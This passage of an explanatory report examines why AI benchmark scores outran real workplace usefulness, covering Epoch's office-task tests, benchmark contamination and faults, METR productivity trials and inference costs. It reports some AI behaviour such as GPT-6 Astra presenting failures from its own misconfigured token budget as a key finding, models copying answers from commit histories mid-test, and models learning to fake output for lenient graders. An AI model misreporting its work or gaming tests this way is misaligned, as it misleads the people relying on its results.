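The setting that worked for the older models stopped working because the newer ones produced more polished output. A judge can reject crude work after a quick look, but must inspect work closely to find errors when it looks finished. As models improve, more of the grading therefore depends on close inspection, a skill the judge lacks.

The same weakness also hinders training. A developer who used such a judge in reinforcement learning would sometimes reward the model for a faked picture, and the model would learn to fake more. The problem is less serious when a grader only has to confirm facts. Brand and Burnham consider AI grading reasonable for APEX-Agents, where the grader compares an answer with a list of relatively objective statements.

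### The Epoch Automation Reports

Freelance projects come with little background, whereas an employee has to learn how an organisation works and what it considers good. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own work, an idea that came from its researcher Anson Ho. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho gave the best agents of the time tasks from an ordinary working week, and they failed all of them.

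The larger test of October 2026 used eleven tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

Epoch scored the work against the requirements it would apply to an employee, so a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task to the model. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, though Astra had come close to a perfect score on research mathematics.

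The leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to infer what was wanted from examples or decide what mattered. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a human designer with the same assignment made a simple one.

A more serious failure came in a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test several AI models. Astra set the token budget, which limits how much text a model may produce, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do, when a careful researcher would first have suspected the set-up.

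This kind of mistake is harmful because the report still looks complete. A reader who trusted it would believe something false about the tested models, and could find the error only by checking the experiment's settings. In a contest, an equally bad mistake would lose some points but wouldn't mislead anyone.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six more models. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor scored in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so someone choosing between them on benchmarks alone would have missed this 17-point difference at work.

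Epoch also compared the models with a lower standard, the work of a contractor. Two Claude models met that standard when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and overlook the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

This last weakness appears in other tests as well. The Center for AI Safety found its agents too optimistic about their own work and had to add a second agent as a critic. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game. The model corrected each fault within minutes once Mollick had pointed it out, but it had noticed none of them itself. Judging one's own work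 matters more in paid work than in contests, because a worker has to decide when something is ready to send, while contest organisers decide what is good enough.

The models did handle some open-ended work well. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, also told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter that would alert equipment sellers to planned park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of business students had produced the plan by the end of a semester. He stopped the trial before the model could try to run the business, so the trial shows good planning but not whether customers would have paid.

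Epoch's results come from about a dozen tasks at one small research organisation, and the choice of tasks makes the models look worse. Epoch had removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. If an organisation drops every task that AI has mastered, AI will always fail the ones that remain. AI could therefore be steadily automating more of the organisation's work even though no model passed any task.

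### Why scores can rise before use does

Hong and colleagues suggest that the economic effects may have been slow because employers judge work against a threshold. If an employee had submitted work that met 65% of the requirements, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back. An agent's work at that level can still help, but the task stays with a person, who has to find and fix the faults. The organisation can hand the task over to the agent only when the work meets the full standard.

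Suppose an agent meets 65% of the requirements on each of eleven tasks, and a later version meets 95%. The organisation still cannot hand over any of the tasks, but another five points would allow it to hand over all eleven. The average score would rise steadily while the number of automated tasks stayed at zero and then jumped. Epoch's results fit the first part of this pattern, since the best average rose from 65% in October to about 82% in November with no task passing in either month.

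Work below the threshold can still be useful if checking and repairing it takes less time than doing it from scratch. Suppose an analyst would need ten hours to write a report. If the analyst can check an agent's draft in two hours and repair it in five, the draft saves three hours. But if the draft contains an error like the one in Astra's pilot experiment, the analyst might spend eight hours just finding it, and would have been better off writing the report alone. Experienced programmers lost time in a similar way in the METR trial of early 2025, where they worked more slowly with AI. The usefulness of unfinished work therefore depends on how easy its faults are to see as well as how many there are.

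Thresholds also differ between tasks and between buyers. A contractor's standard is lower than an employee's, and a shop owner who needs a quick flyer may accept what an advertising agency would reject. AI agents will therefore reach the thresholds at different times, more likely in a series of small jumps than in a single large one. The Remote Labor Index already shows this, because it counts only projects good enough for a client to accept. By late 2026, agents were frequently crossing thresholds on that measure, but national statistics would show little of this until clients had learned which projects they could hand over.

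As Hong and colleagues point out, models may be meeting the easier requirements first. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. A model that scores 65% may therefore have more than a third of the difficulty left, and the last few points may take longer to gain than all the earlier ones.

### What a perfect score would leave undone

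Even an agent that passed every project would not have taken over the jobs the projects came from. Brand and Burnham point out that in all three benchmarks they compare, the agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one piece of work. At work, people go back and forth to find out what is wanted, and they must consider a company's policies, procedures and strategy, none of which appear in the tests. The designers also removed confidential and personal information from the files, which probably made the tasks simpler than the originals.

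Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* adds that self-contained tasks leave out what happens between them, such as attending meetings or winning a client's trust over several years. When OpenAI introduced GDPval, it similarly said that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that someone could write down. Companies that sell AI have an interest in calming fears about jobs, but that doesn't make the point wrong. Mollick, who rates Fable 5.2 very highly, also observes that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

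Brand and Burnham expect agents that master these benchmarks to change people's jobs the way coding agents have changed programming. People would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results.

If the best score on the Remote Labor Index keeps rising as it did between July and November 2026, agents will complete most of its projects sometime in 2027, and this part of the gap will close. The part that comes from clients, history and unstated wishes could last longer, because the index's projects were chosen to exclude it.

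## Did benchmark scores overstate what the models could do?

Models with near-perfect benchmark scores did much worse on freelance projects and on Epoch AI's office tasks. Some people respond that the benchmark scores were inflated, which can mean four different things. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, so that a model reproduces answers it should have worked out. The test may contain wrong answers or be badly graded. Developers may have trained their models to do well on the test. Or the score may correctly measure how well a model does the test's own tasks but be a poor guide to how well it does anything else.

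### Leaked answers

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, so if a benchmark's questions and answers are online, a model may learn them too. Researchers call this contamination. Benchmarks made from public material are the most exposed. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, consists of 500 programming tasks, each based on a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch must pass automated tests that the model cannot see. But the original fix is online, so the model may have seen it in training.

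The best evidence of contamination comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task, varying the prompts over 15 turns to draw out details that could only have come from training. All three (versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced parts of the task descriptions or the original fixes for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including the line numbers.

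Such memories can raise a score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a specific parameter name that the task description never mentioned. The model's written reasoning included the name and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added about six points to GPT-5.2's score. It may also have helped on easier tasks, but OpenAI doesn't estimate the total effect.

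OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder leaks. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Keeping the benchmark out of the training data would not have prevented this, because the models found the answers during the test.

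### Wrong answers and bad grading

Faults in a test can raise or lower scores, and those in FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, lowered them. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores then rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The rise makes sense because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong.

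OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified also underrated models in this way. Experienced engineers examined 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required details missing from the description. One set of tests called a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave the function any other name failed.

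That makes 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if every task OpenAI did not examine was sound. An earlier review by Epoch AI had put the share of flawed tasks at 5–10%. On OpenAI's figures, a model that relied on the descriptions alone would struggle to score above 84%, and the record in February 2026 was already 80.9%. Near the top of the scale, recalling the original fix may have been one of the few ways left to gain points.

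SWE-Bench Pro turned out to be worse. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI stopped recommending it. Many of these tasks had overly strict tests or vague instructions, but some of the faults helped the models. OpenAI's AI-assisted review found that 4% of the tasks had tests so loose that an incomplete repair could pass, while its engineers put the figure at 9%. The best pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through incomplete repairs, lucky guesses or answers it already knew.

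Agent benchmarks also have faults that raise scores and faults that lower them. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, reports that seven out of ten popular ones contained shortcuts or impossible tasks. One of the ten, WebArena, used a language model for some of its grading, and the model made mistakes on sums as simple as 45 + 8. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index also scored newer models too highly.

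### Training towards the test

Even without leaked answers, a developer can raise a score by training a model on many similar problems. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) calls it "benchmaxxing" when developers pursue high scores while their models lag at the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure. A developer can also fit the scaffold to the test by adjusting it until the score goes up. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%.

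Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that training towards tests could explain much of the gap (Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*). His argument has two premises. The first concerns how developers choose training tasks. When they train a model to continue text, they use all the text they can get, but reinforcement learning requires them to decide which tasks the model should practise. Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams producing such tasks, and he suspected that these teams take inspiration from benchmarks, perhaps without meaning to, because they want good results when the model is released.

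Practice on benchmark-like tasks would do little harm if it also made a model better at related tasks. Sutskever's second premise is that models generalise far worse than people, so most of the improvement is on tasks close to the ones they practised. As an example, he describes a model that fixes a programming bug by introducing a second one and then, when the user points this out, brings back the first.

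Sutskever describes two students of competitive programming. One wants to be the best, practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and succeeds. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks the models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers gather every contest problem ever set and then generate more.

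The analogy shows that a high score is weaker evidence of general ability when it took more practice to get, but not that practice does any harm. The second student had a talent, which Sutskever calls the "it" factor, before the 100 hours of practice, and the first student would not acquire it by practising less. The premise about training teams is also hard to check, because Sutskever presented it partly as hearsay and outsiders rarely see what tasks a company trains on.

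Some evidence goes against the premise that models generalise poorly. Models have got better at an Epoch AI benchmark of puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers are unlikely to have trained for. On MirrorCode, where a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But a computer can check the answers in both benchmarks, and Epoch AI considers it an open question how far skills carry over to work that can't be checked this way.

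Models that score well on one benchmark also tend to score well on others, even in different fields. This could mean they have a general ability, as Epoch AI notes, but it could also mean that companies work on each field separately and make sure every new model improves in all of them.

### Code that passes tests and code that people want

Even a fair score on a sound test measures performance only on the tasks in that test. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which law graduates in the United States normally take before they can practise. When a graduate passes, an employer can reasonably assume some abilities that the exam does not cover, such as following a long meeting and noticing what the client avoided mentioning, because most people who can learn that much law can also do these things. Nobody had grounds to assume the same of GPT-4, because a model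 can acquire the exam skills without these other abilities.

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, concludes from such results only that a model that solves a benchmark can do tasks like those in the benchmark. His colleague Tom Adamczewski says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like those in GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than those that followed.

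Programming is the easiest field in which to compare benchmark scores with practical usefulness, because the same patch can be tested automatically and reviewed by someone who has to maintain the code. METR (2026) paid four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they approved only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with an approval rate of 34% would score 50%.

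Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the automated tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged their patches than on the benchmark. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the reported problem, so the tests had been too lenient. The 24-point gap therefore reflects both faulty grading and a real difference between passing a test and writing code that a project would accept.

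METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets feedback and revises, and METR thinks better instructions could have solved many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also more than a year old by the end of 2026.

### Did AI make experienced developers faster?

A patch that a maintainer would reject could still save time as a first draft. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this with a randomised trial, the METR study in which AI slowed developers down. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks they wanted to do, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task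 was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers described each task before the draw, so they could not look faster by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and they still believed afterwards that it had saved them time. Economics experts had predicted a 39% saving, and machine learning experts 38%. Their optimism was understandable, since the best models of the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own.

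The conditions were hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew the projects well. Becker and colleagues warn that the result does not show that AI is useless in other settings or that later models would fail to help in this one.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers instead of 16, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new developers finished them 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero effect. METR considers these speedup estimates unreliable and probably too low, because by then many developers did not want to work without AI.

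Some developers refused to take part in METR's study. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed withheld tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. This removed tasks on which AI would have saved a lot of time, so the average for the remaining tasks understated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining. Measuring time had also become difficult because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

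METR therefore had to change the design. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same tasks, though these would be less like a developer's own work. Another option is to have each developer use AI for every task or for none. Then nobody could hold back individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to join.

Asking workers directly avoids these problems, but the results again depend on how well people judge their own productivity. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a factor of 1.3 a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Together, the second trial and the survey make it likely that AI was speeding up programmers by early 2026, but they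 don't establish by how much.

### How a good average can mislead an employer

Even an accurate benchmark score can mislead an employer whose mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models this problem. "Jagged" means that AI can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. In Gans's model, losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation does most are those the system handles worst.

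Suppose an insurer wants AI to summarise customers' letters and to decide whether a policy covers a claim. The error rates below are invented.

| Task | AI's error rate | Share of benchmark | Share of insurer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising letters | 2% | 50% | 20% |
| Deciding coverage | 30% | 50% | 80% |

The benchmark gives each task equal weight, so its error rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%. The insurer's error rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%. Nobody has cheated and both figures are correct, but the insurer gets about 50% more errors than the benchmark would suggest. An insurer with the opposite mix of work would have an error rate of only 7.6%, so a benchmark can also make a system look worse than it will be in use.

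The mixture of tasks also affects which improvements are worth paying for. If the developer reduced errors on coverage decisions from 30% to 20%, the benchmark's error rate would fall by five percentage points and the first insurer's by eight. Gans therefore recommends that organisations consider auditing their own mixture before committing to a system, and that AI providers publish results for each category of task. A buyer could then weight the results to match its own work.

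The model does not show that most employers resemble the first insurer, but many may, given that the earlier agent benchmarks focused heavily on software and web research.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economist, shows that users can meet more errors than a benchmark suggests even when their work is ordinary. It compares a model's knowledge to a bridge, with a pillar for each thing the model knows and weak planks in between. If half the gaps are two metres long and half are eight, the average gap is five metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long gaps, so the average gap underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A test that counts every gap once therefore understates the risk of crossing. Sampling tasks in the proportions users meet them would avoid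 the error.

Doubling the number of pillars shortens the gaps to one and four metres. The whole bridge is safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer gaps. Similarly, a better model makes fewer errors, but they remain just as unevenly spread across tasks. A user who knew which tasks AI did reliably could benefit at once by using it only for those. Gans argues that learning this from experience can be slow when the tasks vary a lot.

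### What leaked answers cannot explain

Leaked answers cannot explain the strongest results. The problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad were new, and systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six, according to The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026). Google's solutions went to the judges anonymously, and two judges scored each one. The Riemann hypothesis is an even clearer case, because no proof existed to leak.

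Training towards the test is harder to rule out for the Olympiad, because Google had prepared its model for such problems. But nobody had proved the conjecture before, so no developer could have trained a model on past proofs of it. Whatever practice the model had, its ability carried over to a new problem within mathematics.

The mathematical results do not show that the same ability carries over to a bathroom design or an insurance claim, so they do not answer the last of the four complaints. Most of the scores probably measured fairly what models could do on the tests, but people wrongly treated them as measures of work in general. Contamination inflated some public coding scores, but the faults reviewers found in tests often lowered scores. Training towards tests probably made scores a worse guide to other work, because it improved models most on the kinds of task that benchmarks already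 contained.

This part of the gap should close quickly in fields where developers can build training tasks that closely resemble the work, as they have in software. It could last much longer in fields where computers can't check the results, unless models begin to apply skills they learn elsewhere.

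## What did the headline results cost, and did cost keep AI out of ordinary work?

Even a model that does a job well won't take the work over if it costs more than the person who does it now. Inference cost, the cost of running a trained model on a task, was very high for some of the headline results, because developers can often raise a score by letting a model compute for longer.

### How extra computing raises a score

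Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies charge by the token. A model that writes out more reasoning before it answers uses more tokens but has more chances to notice a mistake or try a second method. An agent with a larger budget can run its code, see what fails and fix it.

A developer can also have the model attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The real gain is usually smaller, because attempts by one model tend to fail for the same reasons. The system also has to pick out the correct attempt, since choosing at random would make ten attempts no better than one. Checking the attempts costs almost nothing when the answer is a Lean proof or a program with good tests. Without such a check,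 the system can submit the most common answer or use a second model to choose.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models from 2025 and early 2026 with much larger computing budgets than usual. Going from one million to ten million tokens per attempt raised FrontierMath scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though the test used only 12 of the benchmark's problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose by a similar amount. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a budget hundreds of times the usual size added only 0.3 points.

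On some tests, models gained much more from repeated submissions when they learned after each one whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. Even the 9-point gain is overstated, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Someone who pays for a single finished piece of work would therefore gain less from extra computing than the benchmark curves suggest.

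Long tasks need the most computing. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tokens an agent needs in cybersecurity and software engineering grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. In one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

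### Documented costs and times

The best-known expensive result is from December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model attempted ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids that most people find easy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a score of 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, at about $20 a puzzle. With 1,024 samples and 172 times as much computing, o3 scored 87.5%. The foundation gave no price for the larger run, but the same rate implies about $3,400 a puzzle, and the foundation later raised its cost estimate roughly tenfold. It thought a person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

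Google DeepMind published no price for AlphaProof's 2024 Olympiad runs, which lasted up to three days on some problems.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. That is nearly $1,700 an hour, far more than a cryptographer earns. But years of expert review had missed the flaw, so nobody could have bought the same result from a person for less. A high inference cost matters much less for a discovery like this than for a task that thousands of people already do.

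GPT-6 Astra's results on office software are closer to ordinary work. OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. An agent updating customer records overnight can take 40 minutes, but that is far too slow when a customer is waiting on the phone. OpenAI also sells a mode that runs up to twice as fast at twice the price.

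OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra. A run of 30 million tokens would therefore cost between $300 and $1,500, depending on the mix of input and output and before any special rates for text the model has already processed. OpenAI did not say how many tokens Astra used for its near-perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, so readers can't work out what those results cost.

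### When it pays to try AI first

An agent doesn't have to succeed every time to be worth using. Suppose a client can hire a person for a price W. The client first runs an agent, at cost C, and spends R on checking its work. With probability p the work is good enough and the client pays nothing more. If it isn't, the client hires the person after all. The expected cost of trying AI first is

C + R + (1 − p) × W,

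which is less than W exactly when

p × W > C + R.

The left side is the amount the client can expect to save on hiring, and the right side is what the client spends checking whether the agent succeeded.

This condition assumes that the check catches every failure, that failed work is worthless and that the delay does no harm. AI would be a worse choice if some errors went undetected, and a better one if failed attempts could be used as drafts. Clients have to check people's work too, so W should include the cost of checking.

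The Remote Labor Index provides realistic values for W and C. Its projects cost about $630 on average, rounded down here to $600. For the July 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 per project for most models and at $150 for Claude Fable 5, whose tokens were more expensive. It chose the caps so that most runs would finish without reaching them, so they are upper bounds on the typical cost. With W = $600 and C = $150, p must exceed 25% even if checking costs the client nothing.

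| Model | Success rate (p) | Spending cap (C) | Expected saving (p × W) | Left for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, July 2026 | 6.3% | $50 | $38 | −$12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | $150 | $95 | −$55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $150 (assumed) | $248 | $98 |

The last row combines Fable 5.2's score with Fable 5's spending cap. This assumes that Fable 5.2 stayed within that cap, but Anthropic tested it at a high-effort setting that may have cost more than $150 a project.

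On these figures, a client who tried AI first on every project would have lost money or at best broken even in July. By November the same policy could have saved money, provided checking cost less than $98 a project. At the freelancers' rate of about $22 an hour, $98 would buy roughly four and a half hours of checking. An expert charging $120 an hour would have to finish within 49 minutes.

The July result is less certain than it looks in the table, because the caps overstate the cost. If Fable 5's runs had cost $75 on average, the client would have had $20 left for checking instead of a $55 loss.

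The size of the project matters even more. The median project cost $200, so an agent would have to succeed 75% of the time to break even at $150 per run, although a small project would probably use much less than that $150 cap. For a $10,000 commission, a $150 attempt would pay for itself at any success rate above 1.5%, again excluding the cost of checking the work. The agents did about as well on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones, so clients could expect some of the savings to come from large projects.

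Clients can also apply the condition to each kind of project separately, and try AI only where it is met. An agent with an average success rate of 16% could then save money on some kinds of project and waste it on the rest.

### Cheap runs that still fail

Many agent runs cost far less than these caps. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of professional projects that experts had already completed, often over days or weeks. A run of a leading agent cost $3–10 on average and took from tens of minutes to several hours.

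GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, passed 24% of the public tasks at about $3.60 a run. If a person would charge $400 for one of those tasks, a modest price for even one day of expert work, the expected saving is $96, over 25 times the cost of the run. Run cost therefore can't explain why a firm would hesitate to use such an agent. The better explanation is that the agent fails about three times out of four, and someone has to check which results are usable. It passed none of the hardest group of tasks, so even free runs would have saved the client nothing on those.

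More expensive agents did not reliably do better work either. Claude Fable 5 in the Claude Code scaffold cost more than four times as much as GPT-5.5 in Codex and passed slightly fewer tasks (22%). Sun and colleagues classified the failures of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Extra computing can be wasted when an agent has misunderstood the request.

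### The cost of adapting a system

The price of a run also leaves out what a firm spends to adapt a system to its own work. An earlier study by Svanberg and colleagues showed how large that cost could be for computer vision, software that interprets images. Two of Svanberg's co-authors summarise the study in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*. The researchers identified 414 tasks that computer vision could replace, asked people who do them how accurate a system would need to be, and estimated the cost of building one that good.

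One example is a small bakery whose staff inspect ingredients by eye. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's work, so a bakery with five bakers earning $48,000 each spends roughly $14,000 a year on it. A system that checked equally well would cost far more. An industrial bakery could spread the cost over many more workers and might find the system worthwhile.

In the earlier condition, C includes a fixed cost that a firm spreads across all its uses of the system. The study found that firms could profitably automate only 23% of vision work, measured by wages. That share would also rise slowly, because even steady growth required the cost of a system to fall exponentially. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

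The same study estimated that the share could reach 88% if providers served whole industries with shared systems at competitive prices. Companies already sell language models in roughly this way. A bakery can send a photograph to a general model and pay for one answer, without paying to train its own system. The 23% figure is therefore a poor guide to what AI could profitably do in late 2026, though firms still have to connect the model to their own files and procedures.

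### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question with a model that OpenAI released in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

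Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given level of performance, at a rate of 75-fold a year. The decline slowed to about 5-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the yearly fall, which range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. All these figures come from tests, so the cost of an acceptable freelance project may not have fallen at the same rate.

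If it did, the $150 run in the earlier example would cost about $12 a year later, and the break-even success rate, excluding the cost of checking, would fall from 25% to 2%. If checking still cost $100 a project, it would then be almost the whole cost, and the break-even rate including it would fall only from 42% to 19%. Even with free computing, that rate would be 17%.

Meanwhile, the best results can become more expensive, because developers build costlier models and users give them longer tasks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the progress on advanced benchmarks to the use of more costly models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) judged that Fable 5.2 was already not worth its price for many tasks.

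In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined the same problem for agents. He used METR's measurements of each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord divided the model's cost for a task of that length by the hours a person would need, which gives an hourly price to compare with a software engineer's $120.

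The agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at the task lengths where they were cheapest, but much more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. A 45-minute task cost about $10 with the agent and $90 with a person, while a two-hour task cost $240 with either. The agent succeeded half the time at both lengths, so the client could expect to save $45 in human labor for the $10 spent on a 45-minute task, but only $120 for the $240 spent on a two-hour task. OpenAI's o3 cost even more, at $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks.

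Ord calls this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of agents is rising, and expects practical use to fall further and further behind the time-horizon records. He also warns that the OpenAI prices were estimates based on an older model and may have been several times too high. Dividing the spending limit by the time horizon probably overstates hourly costs too. METR applies the same limit to tasks of every length. To reach a given horizon, a model must complete some tasks well beyond it, and those require a high limit. A typical task at the horizon may use only a fraction of that limit.

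The newest models can become more expensive even as the price of any fixed level of performance falls. If the best agent costs ten times too much for a job today and prices fall 13-fold a year, equally good work would become affordable in about eleven months. High run costs therefore delay automation by perhaps a year or two. Checking could delay it for longer, because cheaper tokens don't reduce the time an expert needs to inspect finished work.

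## Do small error rates ruin long tasks?

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks, because it has many chances to make one. Olympiad and ICPC problems take people a few hours at most, while a freelance project can take days. If mistakes accumulate, an agent could win contests and still be unable to finish ordinary work.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so an error on one doesn't change the chance of an error on the next, and that a single error ruins the whole task. The agent then completes two steps with probability p × p, and the whole task with probability pⁿ.

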